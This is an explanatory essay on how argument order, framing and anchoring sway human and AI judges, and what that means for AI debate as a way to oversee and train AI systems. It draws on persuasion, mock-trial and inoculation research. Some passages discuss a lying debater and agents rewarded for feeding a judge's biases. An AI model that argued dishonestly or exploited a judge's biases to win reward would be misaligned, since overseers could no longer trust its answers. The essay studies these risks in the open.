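# Argument order, framing and path dependence in human reflective judgment

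## Reflective verdicts and why debate training depends on them

People's judgments depend partly on how they encounter the material they judge. A jury may lean toward the side it heard first. A patient may accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but hesitate when told that 10 in 100 die. Someone who has just thought through one moral dilemma may answer the next one differently from someone who hasn't. Psychologists, legal scholars and philosophers have studied all of these effects experimentally, and the results bear on the older question in ethics of whether a person has a settled answer that careful thought can find.

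The shifts also matter for AI debate, a proposed training method in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge's decision sets their reward. If speaking order affects the decision, it also affects the reward and therefore what the systems learn. On a question of fact, an experimenter can measure the resulting error by comparing the decision with the truth. On a moral or policy question, the only comparison is with what people would say on better reflection. So it matters how large these effects are, whether they survive reflection, and whether anyone can design a training target that accounts for them.

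### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate training in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by self-play, with copies of one system debating each other. After training, nobody has to run the debate, because the system can give the opening answer it has learned to expect will hold up.

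Their running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passport offices. She follows the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, and their choice is some evidence that the other lines would have ended the same way.

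All of this depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, honest argument is the winning strategy. They also give a result from complexity theory. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger than the set of problems such a judge could solve alone. They describe this as an analogy and don't guarantee that it holds for real judges.

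The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest agent and a lying agent each committed to a digit and took turns revealing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games.

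Speaking order mattered even with a classifier as judge. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest agent won 90.4% of games moving second and 87.4% moving first. Without that commitment, it won 81.5% and 67.4%. The classifier saw only the finished set of pixels, not their order, so the gap comes from the rules of the game and not from first impressions. Take a debate of two statements, and let H(x, y) be true when the judge sides with Alice after she says x and Bob says y. If Alice speaks first, she wins only if some x beats every y (∃x ∀y H). If she speaks second, she needs only an answer to each y (∀y ∃x H). The first condition implies the second but not the reverse, so speaking second is never a handicap under perfect play. An order gap between live debaters can therefore arise even when order has no effect on the judge, and an experimenter who wants to isolate the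 judge's part has to keep the speeches fixed and change only their order.

### Questions without an answer key

Irving and colleagues concede that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether debate could lead people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments", but calling a sentiment wrong assumes a standard for judging it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned, the same year, whether truth has the advantage over lies in domains where people can't easily check facts.

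Tests are cleanest when the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems argue over detective stories with known culprits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies only verifiable domains. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that somebody could in theory know the quality of the outputs being judged.

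Whether a city should ban private cars from its centre depends partly on facts such as air quality, shop takings and journey times, and two agents can catch each other lying about these. After they have settled the facts, people will still weigh cleaner air against the freedom to drive, and no experimenter can look up the right weighting. A developer who wants to reward the better answer therefore has to rely on human judgment at some point to define "better".

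Experimenters still have something to measure. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real job advertisements, randomised whether the name sounded White or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Speaking order seems to be a similar kind of feature. An experimenter who doesn't know whether the car ban is right can still hold that the verdict should not depend on which side spoke first, and can test whether it does.

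### The answer after reflection

Irving and Askell also define the target of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. They argue that people often cannot give the right answer to a hard question because of cognitive and ethical biases, missing knowledge and a limited capacity to think things through. (They add that what is correct may depend on the practices of a particular community.) Alignment could then mean matching the answer a person would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as she liked, and had her biases pointed out in a way that helped her avoid them. We can call that answer her reflective verdict, to distinguish it from the plain verdict a judge gives at the end of a particular debate.

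On this view, debate is a practical attempt to approximate the reflective verdict with the judges and time available. Order effects therefore threaten more than accuracy. If a judge would say yes to the car ban after hearing the speeches in one order and no after hearing them in the other, at most one of her verdicts can match her reflective verdict, and neither transcript shows which.

The same paper concedes that it is unclear whether the idea is well defined for humans. It cites Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such entity, removing a person's biases may produce an answer rather than uncover an existing one, and how someone removes them could then shape the result. Irving and Askell reply that debate doesn't need philosophical consistency, since a back-and-forth meant to convince a person makes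 sense even if she relies on heuristics and emotion. They expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing after reflection, and they want AI systems to recognise such cases and fall back on inaction or further human deliberation. This safeguard is sensible where waiting does little harm, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide which agent to reward in each training debate.

Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies the judge's strengths or weaknesses. If she has a bias but will adjust once an opponent exposes it, debate can lead her to better answers than she could have reached alone. But if she welcomes anything that confirms her bias, she will reward the agents for supplying it, and the trained system will be worse than her unaided opinion. They conjecture that debate helps when the judge's ability is above some threshold and harms when it is below, but they say this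 is only intuition and that the threshold might differ widely from question to question.

Recent results with AI judges suggest that the order of arguments can determine whether debate makes a judge more or less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one set of judges running on Gemma, an openly available model, had 77.0% accuracy before the debate. Accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3%, well below chance, when the same argument came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so this is a weakness of particular models. Testing Gemma in only one order would have given a quite misleading view of how good a judge it is.

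Irving and Askell call their target "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, whose method Norman Daniels later developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her considered judgments, made when she is informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she reaches equilibrium when they fit. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong but that one may lie to protect a refugee must revise one of those beliefs. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she only brings her initial judgments and principles into agreement. In the *wide* version, which Rawls and Daniels favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background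 theories from psychology to economics, and her views may change greatly. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete this process.

Reflective equilibrium is a state of a person's whole outlook, while a reflective verdict is her answer to one question. Both may depend on the path her reflection takes. Rawls acknowledged that the "course of reflection itself" may affect the principles a person settles on, but he set the matter aside. That is easier for a philosopher working out his own view than for a developer choosing what to reward. Whether reflection converges at all is a larger question that needs separate treatment. On the narrower complaint that order and framing distort judgments, defenders of the method reply that knowledge of those distortions is itself one of the background theories, so a careful deliberator can compensate for them. This is partly a claim about what people can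 do, and experiments can test it.

### Order, framing, anchors and paths

An *order effect* is a difference in judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same material appears. It is usually called *primacy* when it favours what came first and *recency* when it favours what came last. Irving and colleagues feared an extreme form of recency, in which each new statement swings the judge to the other side even at the end of a debate. They noted that researchers could detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

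A *framing effect* is a difference in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words, such as saying that ninety of a hundred patients survive an operation or that ten die. *Anchoring* is the influence of an initially presented value on a later estimate. Someone who has just heard a suggested fine of €5,000 will tend to propose a higher fine than someone who heard €500. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens even when the first value is irrelevant.

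*Path dependence* is the broadest of these ideas. A process is path-dependent if its end point depends on the route as well as the material. An order effect on a single verdict is a small example. Over a long stretch of reflection, small order effects might cancel out, or an early one might influence which arguments a person considers later. A short experiment cannot show which happens.

For beliefs about facts there is a clear standard to hold people to. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls order independence an implication of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a person learns A and then B, and wants the odds that a hypothesis h is true:

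odds after A and B = prior odds × P(A | h)/P(A | not h) × P(B | A, h)/P(B | A, not h)

The last two factors multiply to P(A and B | h)/P(A and B | not h), and "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so someone who updates correctly reaches the same probability for h in either order. But Bayes' rule does not determine how much clean air is worth. Requiring order independence for value questions therefore needs a separate defence, and the best one available is the résumé argument, that the order has nothing to do with the merits.

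### Noise, learning and irrelevant features

The same person may judge a close question differently on Tuesday and on Thursday. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as a function that returns a probability distribution over answers, and observes that a training protocol can overcome random noise by sampling enough. If the judge is systematically wrong, the protocol has to ask different questions. Order effects are systematic. If a thousand judges all hear the case for the car ban first, averaging their verdicts won't remove the effect of that order. One reader of Irving's post asked how anybody could check a judge's error rate on questions with no ground truth. That is very hard in general, but we can detect an order effect without knowing the right answer, by comparing the verdicts judges reach under each order.

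People also learn from earlier cases, and they should. Suppose two groups judge whether a doctor may withdraw treatment, and one group has just read about a doctor who gives a lethal injection. If their answers differ, the groups had different material in mind when they answered. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call this an updating effect. They reserve "genuine ordering effect" for cases where everyone has seen everything before answering and the sequence still makes a difference. They argue that an updating effect by itself is no reason to distrust a judgment, since the earlier case may well be relevant.

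They also doubt the sceptical argument from genuine ordering effects. They think the evidence for such effects on philosophical intuitions is weak, and that a rule condemning every judgment sensitive to order would also condemn deliberative reasoning, testimony, memory and perception. This is a good objection to wholesale scepticism, but it is less reassuring for someone training AI debaters. She needs to know how much the judge's answer changes with order, because the agents' reward changes with it, and she can do so without deciding whether human judgment is reliable in general. A judge in AI debate reads both sides before deciding, so if the speeches stay the same and only their order changes, any difference in the verdict is a genuine ordering effect.

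Differences between verdicts that noise and learning don't explain come from dependence on an irrelevant feature. Whether argument order is irrelevant depends on how it was chosen. If the more confident side always asks to speak last, then speaking last carries information, and a judge who takes it into account is reasoning well. An order set by a coin flip carries no information about the answer, so random assignment in these experiments both makes the groups comparable and ensures that judges have no good reason to let order affect their verdicts.

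### Measuring an order effect

The standard design is *counterbalancing*, in which different judges receive the same material in each possible order. In an invented example, an experimenter randomly splits 200 judges between two orders of the same two speeches on the car ban.

| Order | Judges | For the ban | Against the ban | Share for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban side speaks first | 100 | 58 | 42 | 58% |
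| Ban side speaks second | 100 | 44 | 56 | 44% |

The *order gap* is the difference between the two shares, 58 − 44 = 14 percentage points. It is a primacy effect because it favours the first speaker. A majority backs the ban in one order and rejects it in the other. With 100 judges per order, however, the standard error is 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 28. An experiment of this size can barely distinguish such a gap from none.

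An *odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares. The odds in favour of the ban are 58/42 = 1.38 when its side goes first and 44/56 = 0.79 when it goes second, so the odds ratio is about 1.76. A value of 1 would mean no effect. Odds ratios are convenient in statistical models, but they can make a small change look large when an answer is rare. If support rose from 2% to 4%, the odds ratio would be about 2.0, larger than in the table, though support would have grown by only two judges in a hundred.

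Many experiments ask for a rating instead of a choice, and they usually report *Cohen's d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If one group rates the ban 4.6 out of 7 on average, the other rates it 4.1, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.33. By Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. About 63% of the higher group would score above the lower group's average. A common conversion puts the odds ratio of 1.76 at a d of about 0.31, so the two invented results are of similar strength, although only the earlier one, based on choices, shows how many verdicts changed.

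Published effects are not always on the same scale. Liu and colleagues gave one side of each debate a rhetorical device, such as jargon or extra length, and estimated its effect on 369 people with the model logit P = α + βX, where P is the probability of choosing side A. X is +1 when side A has the device, −1 when side B has it and 0 when neither does. They report the effect as Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and find a shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because of the ½, their figure is half the difference between the two manipulated conditions, so the 14-point gap in the table would be 7 points on their scale. Their data also cannot isolate an order effect, because side A always spoke first and no story ran in both orders.

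Finally, the gap between groups shows only the minimum share of judges whom the order affects. Each judge sees one order, so nobody observes what she would have said after the other. A 14-point gap means that at least 14% of judges would have given a different verdict had the order changed. The true share could be much higher if some judges favour the first speaker and others the last, because their shifts cancel in the totals. Many judges' verdicts could therefore depend on who spoke first even when the gap is zero.

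## Primacy and recency when people hear two opposing arguments

For 25 years after 1925, the accepted view was that a speaker should argue first rather than last. It came from an experiment by Frederick Hansen Lund, who wrote arguments for and against three propositions, one of them about whether all men should have equal political rights. According to Murphy and Murphy's *Experimental Social Psychology*, six groups of twenty students took part, three reading the case in favour first and three the case against first. Every student rated their belief in each proposition from −10 to +10 before reading anything, after the first text and after the second.

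In one group of students, average belief in the first proposition rose 6.3 points after the affirmative text, from +0.5 to +6.8, then fell 3.5 points after the negative one, to +3.3. Better affirmative paragraphs could explain one group's ratings, but Lund had counterbalanced the order, and Murphy and Murphy report that the first text had far more influence than the second across all the data. Lund concluded that there was a "law of primacy in persuasion".

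The law held until 1950, when Cromwell reported that later arguments were more persuasive. In 1957 Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published a book on the subject, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Primacy/Recency Effects*, reports that many studies found primacy, others found recency, and some found neither. These mixed results ruled out a general law, so psychologists began to look for the conditions that favour one or the other. They found many, and Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966), in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, remarked that attempts to fit them into a single theory had not fully succeeded. Their own scheme assumes that some variables are better than others at producing primacy or recency.

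### A week's delay

Miller and Campbell showed in 1959 that one of these conditions is time. They edited transcripts from a damages suit over a defective vaporiser so that everything supporting the plaintiff formed one long block and everything supporting the other side formed another. Then they varied when people heard the blocks and when they gave their judgment. The middle three columns of the table follow the account in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*. The last column contains invented numbers, which the text below explains.

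| Condition | Between the blocks | Before the judgment | Side that gained | Pull of first and second block (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No delay | No delay | Neither | 9 and 9 |
| B | No delay | One week | First | 4 and 3 |
| C | One week | No delay | Last | 4 and 10 |

The usual explanation is that people are persuaded by what they remember. This fits condition C well, because listeners make their judgment just after hearing the second block and have had a week to forget the first. LibreTexts reports that people who waited a week between blocks did remember much more about the side they heard last.

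However, forgetting alone can't explain condition B, because it could never favor the first speech, which is always the older one. The memory account therefore also needs what Smith describes as interference, in which the first of two messages heard without a break makes the second harder to process.

An invented example shows how fading and interference combine. Suppose a block has a pull of 10 on a listener who has just heard it, 9 an hour later and 4 after a week, and suppose interference takes 1 off the second block when it immediately follows the first. If the listener judges right after the second block, the first has faded to 9 and interference has cut the second to 9, so neither side has an advantage. If the listener judges a week later instead, both have faded to 4, but interference still takes 1 off the second, so the first side is ahead. If a week separates the blocks and the listener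 judges right after the second, there is no interference, and the second side leads by 10 to 4.

An account with several adjustable numbers can easily fit three results, so the fit is weak evidence for it. A better test is whether the people who remember more of one side's case are also the people it persuades. Smith reports that memory alone did not strongly predict persuasion, and that results on the delay hypothesis in general were not straightforward. The evidence that delays can determine which speaker gains is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

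A judge in AI debate normally reads both sides in one sitting and decides at once. This matches condition A, in which Miller and Campbell found no order effect. But one lawsuit about a vaporiser is weak evidence that debate judges will show no order effect, and the Gemma judges in the previous section showed a very large primacy effect without any delay.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) gives a reason why order could matter even when nobody forgets anything. It treats a listener as someone who holds a current degree of belief and moves it a little with each new piece of evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe the two steps: people anchor on their present position, and then adjust it according to how strongly the new information confirms or disconfirms it. Let the belief S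 run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let the evidence have a strength between −1 and +1. Then:

new belief = old belief + weight × evidence

The weight depends on the listener's current belief, S. It is proportional to S for negative evidence and to 1 − S for positive evidence. The examples here set both constants of proportionality to 1. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. When someone is nearly convinced, negative evidence lowers their belief more, and positive evidence adds little because their belief is already close to its maximum.

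A listener who starts at 0.5 and hears two arguments of equal and opposite strength, +0.6 and −0.6, would end up favoring whichever she heard last. If the positive argument comes first, her belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6, to 0.8. The negative argument then has a weight of 0.8, so it lowers her belief by 0.48, to 0.32. If the negative argument comes first, her belief falls to 0.2, and the positive argument then raises it by 0.8 × 0.6, to 0.68.

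Order makes no difference to a listener who follows Bayes' rule. For example, the positive argument might be four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, and the negative one four times as likely if it is false. If she starts at even odds, she ends at even odds whichever argument she hears first.

| Way of updating | Start | After the first argument | After the second argument |
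|---|---|---|---|
| Belief adjustment, positive first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Belief adjustment, negative first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Bayes' rule, positive first | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule, negative first | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Both ways of updating give the same belief after the first argument. They differ only in how they treat the second, which the belief-adjustment formula overweights because the first has just moved the listener's belief away from the position the second supports.

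The size of the order effect follows from a few lines of algebra. Call the strengths of the two arguments p and q, both as positive numbers. A positive argument moves the listener from S to S + (1 − S)p, and a negative one moves her from S to S(1 − q). The two orders then give:

- positive first: S(1 − p)(1 − q) + p(1 − q)
- negative first: S(1 − p)(1 − q) + p

Subtracting one line from the other leaves pq. In the example that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the distance between 0.32 and 0.68. The starting belief drops out, so on this model order affects an open-minded listener and a committed one equally. The effect also grows with the strength of both arguments, so better debaters would make order matter more.

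In the model, order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way. Each positive argument reduces the listener's remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed proportion, and the order of these reductions doesn't change the final belief. Ibrahim and Shehata list strong recency for conflicting evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence as the model's main predictions.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested this and found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces were farther apart in subjective value, as the product pq predicts, and it persisted after people were trained in the task. Accountants were particularly interested in the model because, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) points out, auditors receive and weigh their evidence in sequence. *Belief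 Revision in Accounting* (2005) calls the model an integral part of accounting research on how people revise beliefs.

Professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts gave tax professionals information about ambiguous tax treatments in different orders and also varied what the client wanted. The order affected the experienced professionals but the client's wishes did not, and the reverse was true of the inexperienced ones.

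Lund's old experiment fits the model poorly. His students rated their belief after each text, which is the step-by-step updating the formula describes, so the second text should have had more influence. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the rating of the group described above rose from 0.525 to 0.84 after the affirmative text, which implies an argument of strength 0.66. An equally strong negative text should have lowered it to 0.28, or about −4 on Lund's own scale, but it fell only to +3.3. Weak negative arguments are unlikely to explain this, because half the groups read the negative side first and the earlier text still had more influence overall.

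Whether Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency depends on whether people update a stated judgment at each step or report one only at the end, and on whether the task is simple or complex, according to Linne, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2022) in *Sequential information processing in persuasion*. A mock trial by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) supports part of this, as summarised in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, a review of courtroom experiments by Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017). When people estimated the probability of guilt after every new piece of evidence, later evidence always counted for more. When they gave only one estimate at the end, later evidence counted for more only if they had also received background information. Asking a debate judge for a running score, perhaps to see which speech changed her mind, may therefore add to the recency effect.

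### How hard the audience thinks

Smith reports evidence from Duane Wegener and his colleagues, including Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), that primacy tends to appear when people are motivated and able to process what they hear, and recency when motivation or ability is low. Haugtvedt and Wegener take what they call an attitude-strength perspective. People who think carefully about the first speech form a firm opinion that the second speaker then has to change, while people who are half listening have no firm opinion to defend and adopt whichever view they heard last.

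An experiment by Kassin, Reddy and colleagues (1990) fits this pattern. They showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence, with an explanation from the prosecution or the defence either before or after it. In Engel and colleagues' summary, people who enjoy thinking hard were influenced more when the explanation came before the evidence, and people who don't were influenced more when it came afterwards.

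This is discouraging if it is right, since attentive judges would only exchange one order effect for the other. But Smith also cites work by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues on how people form impressions of others, which found that both primacy and recency tend to shrink as people feel more personally responsible for a decision or think it matters more. The two lines of research may be measuring different kinds of effort. A person who thinks hard because the topic interests her may make up her mind early and then defend her view, while a person who will have to answer for her decision has a reason to wait until she has heard everything. That is a guess, which an experiment could test by varying interest and accountability separately.

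### Early arguments colour later ones

In the belief-adjustment model, each argument has a fixed strength and only its weight changes. Linne and colleagues question whether strength is fixed. In their view, the same argument can look weak or strong depending on what the listener heard before it.

In one experiment, people read moderately strong arguments for a traffic construction project. Those told beforehand that the arguments came from a majority found them more convincing than those told they came from a minority. The difference disappeared when people learned the source only after reading. A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have given the source the same weight whether they learned it before or after reading.

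Linne and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to effort. Reinterpreting an earlier argument takes more work than reading the next one in the light of what one already thinks. First conclusions therefore tend to persist, and listeners interpret later material in a way that agrees with them, an effect known in the theory as assimilation. When later material contradicts the first conclusion too plainly for that, the theory predicts a contrast effect, in which the listener's reading of the new material moves even further from her first conclusion. To illustrate how to test for these two effects, Linne and colleagues ran an experiment in which 216 people received the same arguments in different orders. They offer the result as an initial demonstration of contrast.

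They admit that they don't yet know how large the discrepancy must be before assimilation turns into contrast. This is a serious gap because opposing speeches in a debate disagree by design. Until someone locates that threshold, the theory fits both a judge who hears the second speech as milder than it was and a judge who hears it as more extreme.

Letting earlier information colour later information is sometimes good reasoning. In another study that Linne and colleagues describe, people learned that a restaurant cooked only with fresh ingredients and then that its menu was short. A short menu would normally count against a restaurant, but people who believed that short menus go with fresh food took it more favourably. However, listeners seem to use earlier information to interpret later information more readily than the reverse, so the connections they notice depend on the order in which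 they hear things.

### What listeners expect from the order

People also use their knowledge of how speakers usually arrange a case to infer which arguments are important. *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003) contrasts this idea with theories that attribute order effects entirely to mental processes such as fading attention. In three studies, it found that an argument had the most influence when it appeared where people expected the most important one to be. The order effects disappeared when the researchers made that expectation less applicable.

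Part of the order effect in laboratory studies could therefore arise because people apply the rules of ordinary conversation to material that an experimenter has shuffled. A judge who knows about the shuffling might stop applying them, though the three studies concern expectations about arguments in a message, not about opposing speakers in a formal debate.

Block size may also matter. LibreTexts notes that short chunks create more beginnings and endings, where material has an advantage. Lund's study and Miller and Campbell's each presented all of one side's material in a single block, so one side came first and the other last. A debate in several rounds gives each side some early and some late positions, but it still has only one opening and one closing turn.

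### The last word in court

Legal systems order closing arguments differently. In American federal criminal trials the prosecution argues first, the defence responds, and the prosecution then rebuts. German law gives the defendant the last word. If the prosecution answers the defence lawyer's closing argument, the lawyer may speak again, and the prosecution may not reply. Engel and colleagues point out that the German rule makes sense only if the last speaker has the advantage. If primacy were the stronger effect, the American prosecution's rebuttal might be harmless, and reformers would have to worry about its opening instead.

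Mock trials, in which volunteers act as jurors, have produced conflicting results. Stone (1969) had people mark a tentative verdict after reading each side's case and found clear primacy. Walker, Thibaut and colleagues (1972) varied which side came first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak, and found significant recency in three of their four conditions. Pennington (1982) found a primacy effect on guilty verdicts when the strongest witness statements came first. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence was most likely to influence jurors when it came late.

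Part of the disagreement may come from what each speech contains. Insko (1962) varied whether a statement gave only its own side's case or also discussed and dismissed the evidence against it. Recency appeared when only the second statement dealt with the counter-evidence. Primacy appeared when only the first did and people already knew that the facts were in dispute. In both cases the statement that dealt with the opposing evidence did better, so content may have mattered more than position (the next section covers refutation in advance).

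Neither Engel and colleagues' review of these trials nor Smith's broader survey reports an average effect size. An average would be hard to interpret because primacy in some experiments would cancel recency in others.

More recent mock trials tend to show recency effects. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), participants read about a homicide with four pieces of evidence, two of them strong evidence of guilt and two weak. They returned more guilty verdicts when the last piece was strong. The effect persisted when the researchers changed which kinds of evidence were strong, making DNA weak in one study and strong in another. In a further study, they tested specifically for primacy, using a different case and six pieces of evidence, and found recency again.

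Engel and colleagues ran two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about Hans, an employee whose company accused him of stealing money from its safe. The thief had used the regular access code, which few people knew. An eyewitness was confident of having seen Hans at the scene, and someone had noticed a car there of the same rare type as his. In his favour, another witness had seen him shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach so quickly. The evidence added up to a probability of guilt above 99.9%. Participants read American jury instructions on reasonable doubt and saw each piece of evidence only once.

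In the first experiment, one group read all five incriminating items before the three exculpatory ones, while another read the two kinds mixed together. The last item that bore on Hans's guilt favoured him in both versions, so the groups differed in how much exculpatory evidence was grouped at the end. Across the two experiments, Engel and colleagues also tested a version in which the defence's evidence came first, and they consistently found recency effects.

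They also tested whether people stick to an early opinion. About half of the participants had to say, midway through the evidence, whether they leaned towards guilty or not guilty. This made no difference to the recency effect, even though people tend to reinterpret evidence to fit a story they have already settled on, which could have favoured whichever side had spoken by then. German judges have to make a provisional assessment of the evidence before they allow a charge to go to trial, so this result is somewhat reassuring for them.

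In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, participants read a short case on a screen, without the witnesses, cross-examination and days of testimony that come before closing arguments in a real trial. The researchers accept that these parts of a trial may cancel the effect of who speaks last.

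## Refuting an argument before the audience hears it

A first speaker can describe the other side's case before its advocate does and explain what is wrong with it. Insko's experiment in the previous section suggested that this helps, since the statement that dealt with the opposing evidence did better. Social psychologists call this *inoculation*, by analogy with vaccines, because showing people a weakened form of an argument together with its refutation makes them resistant to the argument.

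Someone defending the car ban might first warn her listeners that other people will try to change their minds. She then states a mild form of the attack, for example that some shopkeepers worry about losing trade, and refutes it, perhaps by naming a town where sales rose after a similar ban. Later, a shopkeeper with a year of falling receipts presents the full attack. If the inoculation has worked, he persuades fewer of the listeners than he otherwise would have.

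In the theory, the warning gives people a reason to defend their view and the refutation gives them material to defend it with. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) points out that public health campaigns use the same idea to prepare teenagers to refuse cigarettes, alcohol and drugs.

### Supporting a belief and refuting attacks on it

William McGuire, who developed inoculation theory, thought that people mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. In his view, this left them confident but without practice in answering objections, much as someone raised in a germ-free room has no immunity. He therefore tested the theory on what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that almost nobody in the audience had ever heard questioned.

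William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first such experiment in 1961. They compared a *refutational defence*, which mentions arguments against the belief and refutes them, with a *supportive defence*, which only gives reasons in its favour. Fransen (2023) recounts that a strong attack had less effect on people who had first seen weakened counterarguments than on people who had read supporting arguments or nothing.

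McGuire's follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), tested 168 students at the University of Illinois on four health beliefs, including that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year. Each message was about 600 words long. A supportive message developed two arguments for the belief, and a refutational message answered two arguments against it. The attack then developed two counterarguments, either the ones the students had just seen refuted or two new ones. McGuire told the students he was testing their analytic thinking and had them underline the crucial clause in each paragraph. He asked for their own beliefs only afterwards, on a 15-point scale.

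Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 on average, compared with 9.94 after an attack without any defence. The table gives the averages when the defence came before the attack.

| Defence before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | n/a | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
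| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had covered and none against new ones. Supporting arguments alone gave little protection, although they had raised belief to 13.48 before any attack, the highest average in the study. The speech that makes a judge most confident may therefore prepare them poorly for the reply. Students who read both kinds of message kept most of their belief, whether the attack used the refuted arguments or new ones.

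Papageorgis and McGuire had found broader protection in a companion experiment to the 1961 study. According to their abstract, quoted in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and prebunking*, refuting some counterarguments made beliefs more resistant to others that participants had not seen refuted. McGuire adds that this resistance was weaker than resistance to the refuted arguments. He attributed the difference between the experiments to timing. In two earlier studies, days had passed between defence and attack, and he thought people shaken by a refutation used that time to find support for their belief. In the follow-up, the attack came immediately. This explanation fits the good results of the double defence, which gave people the supporting arguments right away.

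McGuire also tested defences that came after the attack, which is the comparison most relevant to a debate. He had predicted that a later defence would work better, but he found no reliable difference. With refutation alone, belief averaged 12.16 when the refutation came before the attack and 12.31 when it came after. The double defences did slightly better after the attack (11.93 against 11.40), but that difference could easily be due to chance. A side that waits and then answers therefore seems to lose nothing. McGuire suspected that order made no difference because everything took place in one session, and he wanted a further study with longer intervals. A debate judge also reads everything in one sitting, so this limitation matters less for her.

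His choice of beliefs is a bigger obstacle. He warned that his results might not apply to controversial questions, where people already know that others disagree. Nearly all questions that call for a debate are of this kind. He expected supporting arguments to be more effective on these questions, because people would be motivated to use them, and he thought people might even avoid refutations that reminded them how strong the opposition was.

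### Strength and decay of the protection

Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis statistically pooled 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculation protected beliefs better than supportive messages did. It also protected them better than no message, with an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4, between Cohen's benchmarks for small and medium effects. Several details did not match the theory. Refutations protected people equally well against the arguments they covered and against other arguments, so McGuire's finding of no protection against new arguments looks like an exception.

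Stronger warnings did not produce significantly more resistance, which fits poorly with the theory that the warning motivates people to resist. Resistance was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and it declined after two weeks. McGuire had expected it to grow at first, while people looked for support for their views, and then to fade.

More recent experiments have tested whether reminders can slow the decline. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes a study that used a video to inoculate people against misinformation. People later reminded of its content kept the full effect after 30 days, while those who got a renewed warning or watched the video again kept about 86% of it. Reminders showed no significant advantage in similar studies with texts and a game, and they did not reliably raise people's reported motivation, even when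 they improved recall. Like the 2010 result on warnings, this suggests that inoculation works mainly by giving people an answer they can remember.

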